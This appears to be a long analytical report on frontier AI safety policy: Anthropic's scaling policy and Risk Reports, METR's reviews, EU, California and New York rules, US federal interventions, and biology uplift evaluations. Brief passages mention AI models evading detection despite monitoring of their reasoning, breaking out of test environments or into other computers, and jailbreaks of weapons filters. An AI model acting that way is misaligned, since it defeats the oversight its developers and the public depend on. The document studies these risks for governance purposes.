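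| **Automated research:** the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, alignment assessments and better internal attacks on its own safeguards | Protection against theft by states and misuse by any insider, including the chief executive, and a strong argument that the models lack dangerous goals |

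The two columns on the right differ most in the last row. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic had to pause training if it couldn't provide that. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can continue with weaker security if it carries out its own plan and describes the gap in a Risk Report.

Even the recommendations depend on what counts as a "strong argument". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about this and would prefer outside bodies to decide.

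Anthropic sets out its plans in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to meet it. In February, for example, it aimed to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters by 1 January 2027, one that did at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. A dated goal with a stated comparison is much easier to check than a promise to "improve testing", but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

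### What goes into a Risk Report

A system card describes one model, usually at its release, whereas a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy is included automatically.

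In its risk reports, Anthropic must describe the ways its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Each report must also cover any significant departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, decisions to use new models internally, and missed Roadmap goals.

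If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish one.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public version can omit material for legal, commercial, safety, privacy or other reasons, but Anthropic has to acknowledge each omission. At least 200 employees see the full text.

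An outside review is compulsory in two cases:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. The company asks them to publish their comments on the report within 30 days, but they cannot block a release.

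### What can stop a release

No test score or capability threshold now stops a release automatically. The policy leaves four possible barriers:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide against it. They have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it.
2. The board and the Trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.
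3. Anthropic would break its word if it released a model above either weapons threshold without protections of at least ASL-3 strength.
4. An appendix requires delay in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

The second barrier is new. Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a rival without the board's permission, so the current policy adds a check where competitive pressure is strongest. But the board and the Trust approve only the reports, so Anthropic can release a model between reports with only the separate analysis, which the policy doesn't require them to approve.

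The third barrier is uncertain because, as Williams and Freund point out, the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep one of its promises. In other situations, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision with the same two executives.

### Four revisions in five months

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defined the research threshold as a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity; made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
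| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new types of weapon; changed the rules for analyses between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold; allowed a gap of up to 30 days between a report's coverage date and publication; required disclosure of redactions; limited guaranteed access to the full report to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

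Anthropic's rewritten weapons threshold covers less destructive weapons but requires more of the model. In the February text, a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping teams make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. Now the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model has to replace world-leading specialists, of whom there might be a few hundred.

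In July, Anthropic changed its research threshold to exclude cases where AI does much of the research but other obstacles slow progress by as much as AI speeds it up. It did so because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That choice is coherent, but it means AI could take over a large share of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as it couldn't replace the whole research staff.

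### From sixteen answers to "very low"

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, so it was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early indicator of automation in other fields, such as weapons development.

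Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

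*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) examined this reasoning. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, which is not a very low risk, Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent.

METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees could see from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only summaries of them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and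 METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a negative answer.

METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that progress could accelerate enormously even if the model couldn't fully replace a researcher. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people only choose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report.

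METR's review found errors that readers of the public report could not have seen, because Anthropic hadn't published the survey questions. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer. But the policy didn't require this review, and its terms let Anthropic veto publication, though the company didn't do so. By the time METR published its findings on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

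### The August report

Anthropic's second report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the case on misalignment as eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has considered the right threats. A critic can therefore challenge a specific claim. Claude, one of the models covered, reviewed this assessment, and the report includes its review.

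According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered a gap in its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for these exchanges over eleven months.

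This case supports both sides. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure to keep one of its few firm promises, as its policy requires. But its earlier assessment had assumed a protection that was partly missing, and nobody outside the company could have known this.

The most disputed finding concerned the research threshold. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, compared both with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. This route also requires that AI research tools plausibly account for much of the doubling and that further acceleration look likely.

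Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the example, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 would mean growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect that difference.

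METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The same day, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding came from a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish the study's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

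Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for selling its shares that it had met the threshold. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing and explains why a company might rely on forecasts. Test results show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But Anthropic didn't specify which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so readers couldn't check the forecast.

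The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. It may not have required outside review either, because that rule applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written a day earlier that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, although the company was uncertain.

### What Anthropic gave up

The strongest objection to version 3 is that Anthropic withdrew its promise just as it was about to matter. Anthropic had described version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member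 who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a comparison that supporters of the old policy had used in its favour.

Williams and Freund reply that the promise was never unconditional, because version 2 made an exception for competition from less careful rivals. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In their view it had three options: pause and fall behind, use the exception, which would give it a reason to understate its own contribution to the risk, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. This is a good argument about what Anthropic should do now, but it doesn't excuse the company's earlier conduct. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

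They also think the world has lost a valuable signal. A company that stopped work on its best model would convince people that the danger was serious, while a report in which it called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway would cause much less alarm. The defence is that a company can speak more freely when it isn't punished for what it finds. Anthropic's declaration in November that a threshold had been crossed gives this defence weak support, because the company could easily have called the evidence inconclusive. But the declaration had few consequences for the company, and the fear of misleading investors could also explain it. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so the public could easily have missed the warning.

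Anthropic is also criticised for choosing its own Roadmap goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. The company answers that few organisations are equipped to review such reports and that it is still experimenting. Since February, the Trust has gained the power to demand a review, and METR's terms in November allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not used its power for the August report. He also complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions. An outside reviewer could press the company on such points but couldn't make it change its decision.

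Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could add, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability. The company's argument about competition hardly applies here, since neither promise would put it far behind a rival. Board approval would also go further than version 2.2 of the company's policy, which required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer only to inform the board of their decision.

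Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a more favourable view, mainly because the Roadmap and Risk Reports reveal more than other companies disclose, especially about models used internally. They worry that rivals will copy the weaker promises but not the transparency. They also think a company that blames competition for its weaker promises should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky answered in early 2026 that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". By November Anthropic's chief executive was himself arguing for regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside audits, place evaluators inside AI companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

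## Rules set or checked by public authorities

A company that follows its own safety framework writes the rules, applies them to its own models and judges its own compliance. People who want public authorities to take over some of this work object mainly to one company doing all three. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and xAI dropped its numeric limits, without needing anyone's permission. A law is harder to abandon. It also binds a company's rivals, which would ease the competitive pressure Anthropic cited when it weakened its policy.

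The opposing view is that governments know too little about AI and move too slowly. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that practitioners should develop standards from experience and keep refining them. It also argues that a licensing regime would adapt badly and could shield established companies from new competitors. New York's experience supports the point about speed. The governor signed a law on frontier AI in December 2025 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Anthropic published five versions of its policy between those dates.

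The argument about who has the knowledge to set the rules is less one-sided. Companies understand their models far better than officials do, but intelligence agencies are better placed to know how many groups are trying to build a weapon.

Rules in the European Union, California and New York let each company choose its own thresholds, meaning the levels of capability or risk at which it must strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back. They require the company to write these thresholds down, explain them and act on them.

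### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Commission presents it as one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations.

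Under the Code, a company has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each systemic risk, it defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other criteria, except for four risks the Code specifies: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

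Before each release, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may express these estimates as numbers or as labels such as "moderate". It then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must account for the chance that the model might improve after the assessment, that the tests might have missed some of its abilities, or that users might get around the safeguards.

Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented biology model, set a tier at 60 percent on its laboratory questions, and an early version of Heron scored 55. If the company's past tests had understated its models' scores by up to 8 points, the early version's true score could be 63, so an 8-point margin would place it in the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so another company could choose 3 points and treat the same model as below the tier.

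The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Although the company itself decides what risk is acceptable, this is stricter on paper than Google DeepMind's framework, which has no level at which development must automatically stop.

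The developer must then justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The justification must be detailed and include the safety margins used and the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The report must also contain all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials therefore see much more of the evidence than readers of a typical system card, but the Code doesn't require developers to wait for their approval before releasing a model.

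CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies define the tiers in advance, so that they can't relax their standards just before a deployment decision. This protection is limited because a company can update its framework. The company must record how and why it changed the framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. An official could notice that a tier had changed shortly before a launch and question the reasons. But to call the new tier too lenient, the official would have to rely on general terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art".

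### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follows the same approach.

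| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services |

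According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a company can be fined for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a statement that the law prohibits, or failing to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity. New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

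These are small sums for these companies. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in under 11 minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had broken its safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. But a company losing customers to a rival would not delay a major release to avoid a $1 million fine.

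The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because an official can prove a breach of a precise limit more easily than a breach of a vague one. The California law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Even so, the laws improve on a purely voluntary system, in which a company that ignored its framework risked only its reputation.

California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The state legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests.

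New York's rules may become more specific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the amended Act. If the department uses that authority to define an adequate threshold, companies will have less freedom than they do in California.

### OpenAI's two versions of its rule

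OpenAI sets out its legal commitments in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU Code.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
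| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Loss of control | Threshold only for AI self-improvement | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but the public text describes no levels yet |
| At the top level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt |

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They set how severe the harm must be, but not how likely it must be. The statute covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", so the company still has to judge what probability is too high.

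The two documents set almost the same capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, although they differ greatly on the scale of harm. In OpenAI's legal framework, the biology definitions of Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat those of High and Critical. A capability that could contribute to 60 deaths might be well short of one that could contribute to thousands, so one would expect the lower limit on harm to produce a lower capability threshold. OpenAI doesn't explain why it uses the same threshold for both.

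Under the new tiers for loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 if it has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when staff monitor its written reasoning. It reaches Tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

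OpenAI reaches its final decision by weighing all the evidence, as it does under its own framework. It may approve a model for further development, internal use or release if the residual risk is acceptable with "appropriate safety margins", but it gives no figure for acceptable risk or for the margins. It also documents when its justification might no longer hold, as the EU Code requires. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

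California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI's explicit promise to halt development at the Critical level is in a separate document. If OpenAI broke that promise, the Attorney General would probably need a different legal basis for acting, such as a misleading public statement.

### Federal intervention in releases

American federal officials have gone further than these laws by holding back particular models, but they have published much less about how they decide.

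On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of hacking ability. Crossing this threshold only brings a model within the voluntary framework and doesn't trigger any required safeguards. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

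Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its power over exports instead. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to shut off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

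OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

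The public knows very little about the criteria for these decisions. The Commerce Department acted only ten days into the 60 that agencies had to develop the NSA's tests, so it was probably not applying a finished threshold from the executive order. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's explanation that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities and damaged the government's trust. This complaint is about the company's conduct as well as its model, and other developers can't tell from it which test result would lead to the same order or which safeguards would prevent one.

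The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed some of what this left unclear to outsiders: which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a participating company may share its models with foreign governments.

### Whether this is licensing

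Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In a longer piece published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that the system resulted from several steps together rather than any single one. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company can refuse to take part, but it might then face restrictions like the export controls imposed on Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, before the government approved GPT-5.6 for wider release.

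The description fits OpenAI's case, in which the company limited a model's release at the government's request and expanded it once officials agreed. It fits Anthropic's case less well, because the government acted after the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes this as the worst form of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Two cases are also too few to establish that every future model will need approval.

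If the June interventions were a form of licensing, they lacked the features that would make licensing a better decision rule than a company's own framework. They gave outsiders no published standard to compare with the evidence. A company applying for an ordinary licence can usually find out the standard and appeal a refusal, and a reader of OpenAI's framework at least knows what High and Critical mean and who makes the decision.

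Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year, after a contract dispute. Without published criteria, outsiders can't distinguish a response to a dangerous model from retaliation against a company. Officials could also favour a company whose owners they like.

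A public test of hacking ability could help attackers choose a model and let developers train their models to score below the limit. These risks justify keeping the test questions, and perhaps some of the results, classified. They are a weaker reason to hide which models the framework covers, how long a review can last and how a company can challenge a decision.

### The White House accord

In September the administration switched to having companies check themselves with help from outside auditors. On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of protection: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, but the signatories left room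 for later legislation.

The accord had no dates, so the companies agreed some with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the timetable:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

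According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a response to models that break out of their test environments or into other people's computers. The published commitments don't mention a capability threshold for weapons or any finding that would require a company to delay a release.

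*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the companies' commitment as a path towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

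How much the auditors add will depend on what they are allowed to judge. A company with weak internal standards can pass easily if the auditors only check whether it has followed them. If they can also say that the standards are inadequate, they will provide a judgment that Anthropic's outside reviews under version 2.2 did not. The companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to avoid conclusions that would lose it the contract.

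### A legal power to stop training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls on Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. The legislation he outlines would also let the government block training it considered too risky, and would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

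Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up, so it might gain from rules that burden everyone. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary raises the same concern about licensing.

Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by exempting smaller companies, as California and New York do with their revenue limit. The largest companies could still influence the standards, since they employ many of the people who understand the tests. But the waiting period is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because it would most burden the company with the strongest model, which would have to wait while rivals caught up.

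A more practical difficulty is that officials would need a criterion for blocking training. The waiting period is easy to check once someone has defined a "much stronger" model. Deciding whether training is too risky is as hard as deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and officials would have to do it before the model was finished. Congress could write a numeric risk threshold into the law, but officials would still have to estimate the risk. It could instead let an agency set capability thresholds and revise them as tests improve, which would be more flexible but bring back the problem of speed.

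Conner recommends that Congress give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Disclosure and court review would make officials defend a decision like the one in June with evidence, but they wouldn't set the threshold for restricting a model.

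## Can tests show which side of a line a model is on?

Fixed thresholds and numeric limits work only if tests can separate dangerous models from harmless ones. In biology, the studies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly give reason to doubt that tests can do this. In cybersecurity, testers can now sometimes show that a model is above a threshold, but in both fields it is still hard to show that a model is below one.

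### From exam questions to laboratory work

Evaluators usually estimate how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by testing how well it answers questions about failed laboratory procedures. But making a weapon also requires obtaining materials and equipment and doing delicate work by hand, and information alone may not be enough for that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds. The Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evaluations would.

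Researchers can measure part of the gap with an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use AI.

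AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

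Almost everyone had expected AI to help more. The researchers had chosen these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, some of which exceeded experts' scores. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. In both cases, the expected success rate more than doubled with AI.

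Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice wrong answers, such as the incorrect DNA sequences the models often supplied. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

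AI helps novices far more when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to just over 17 percent with it. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The only benchmark with no gain was a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper.

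Even on computer-based tasks, a model's own score was a poor guide to how well its users would do. On most of the benchmarks, the best model working alone beat novices using AI. In molecular biology, the model scored 49.2 percent, compared with 25.3 percent for the novices.

The UK AI Security Institute tested a skill between the two, writing a laboratory plan. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. The institute also mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, so the result from Hong and colleagues may not hold for other tasks or newer models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and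 suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also says people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

The largest of these studies also had a decision rule fixed in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans. Some had only public tools, and others also had an unreleased model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Amazon counted the uplift as material if some measure of quality improved by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the measure's range, both in plans written from scratch and in revisions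 of existing plans.

| Type of weapon | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction (limit 10%) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model gave expert-level instruction often enough to exceed the limit for all four types of weapon, but only one of the four comparisons with a control group confirmed material uplift. A company that judged only the quality of the model's answers would have flagged three more types of weapon than this rule did. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when tested again.

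This rule is good at confirming uplift but much weaker at ruling it out. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the large number of measures they compared, which reduces the chance of a false alarm but makes real uplift easier to miss. One chemistry measure came close to the limit. Under a rule-out standard, Amazon would have had to show that the uplift was smaller than the limit, which is more demanding than failing to show that it was larger.

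Trials like these also take too long for companies to base most release decisions on them, as Anthropic found. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such trials can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their last session. These trials mainly help companies learn how to interpret benchmark scores.

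### Why a low score proves little

As OpenAI repeats in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, test results are only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

Refusals are the easiest part of this problem to correct. Astra refuses many biology questions, so OpenAI calculates a second score that counts each refusal as a correct answer. The four tests in the table are the ones OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology.

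| What the test covers | Limit | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

On the third test, the correction moves Astra from well below the limit to above it. The choice of expert baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's limit of 80 percent is the score a group of experts would get if it always gave its most common answer. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent also gives the 80th-percentile score for individual experts, 63 percent, which Astra reached without any correction.

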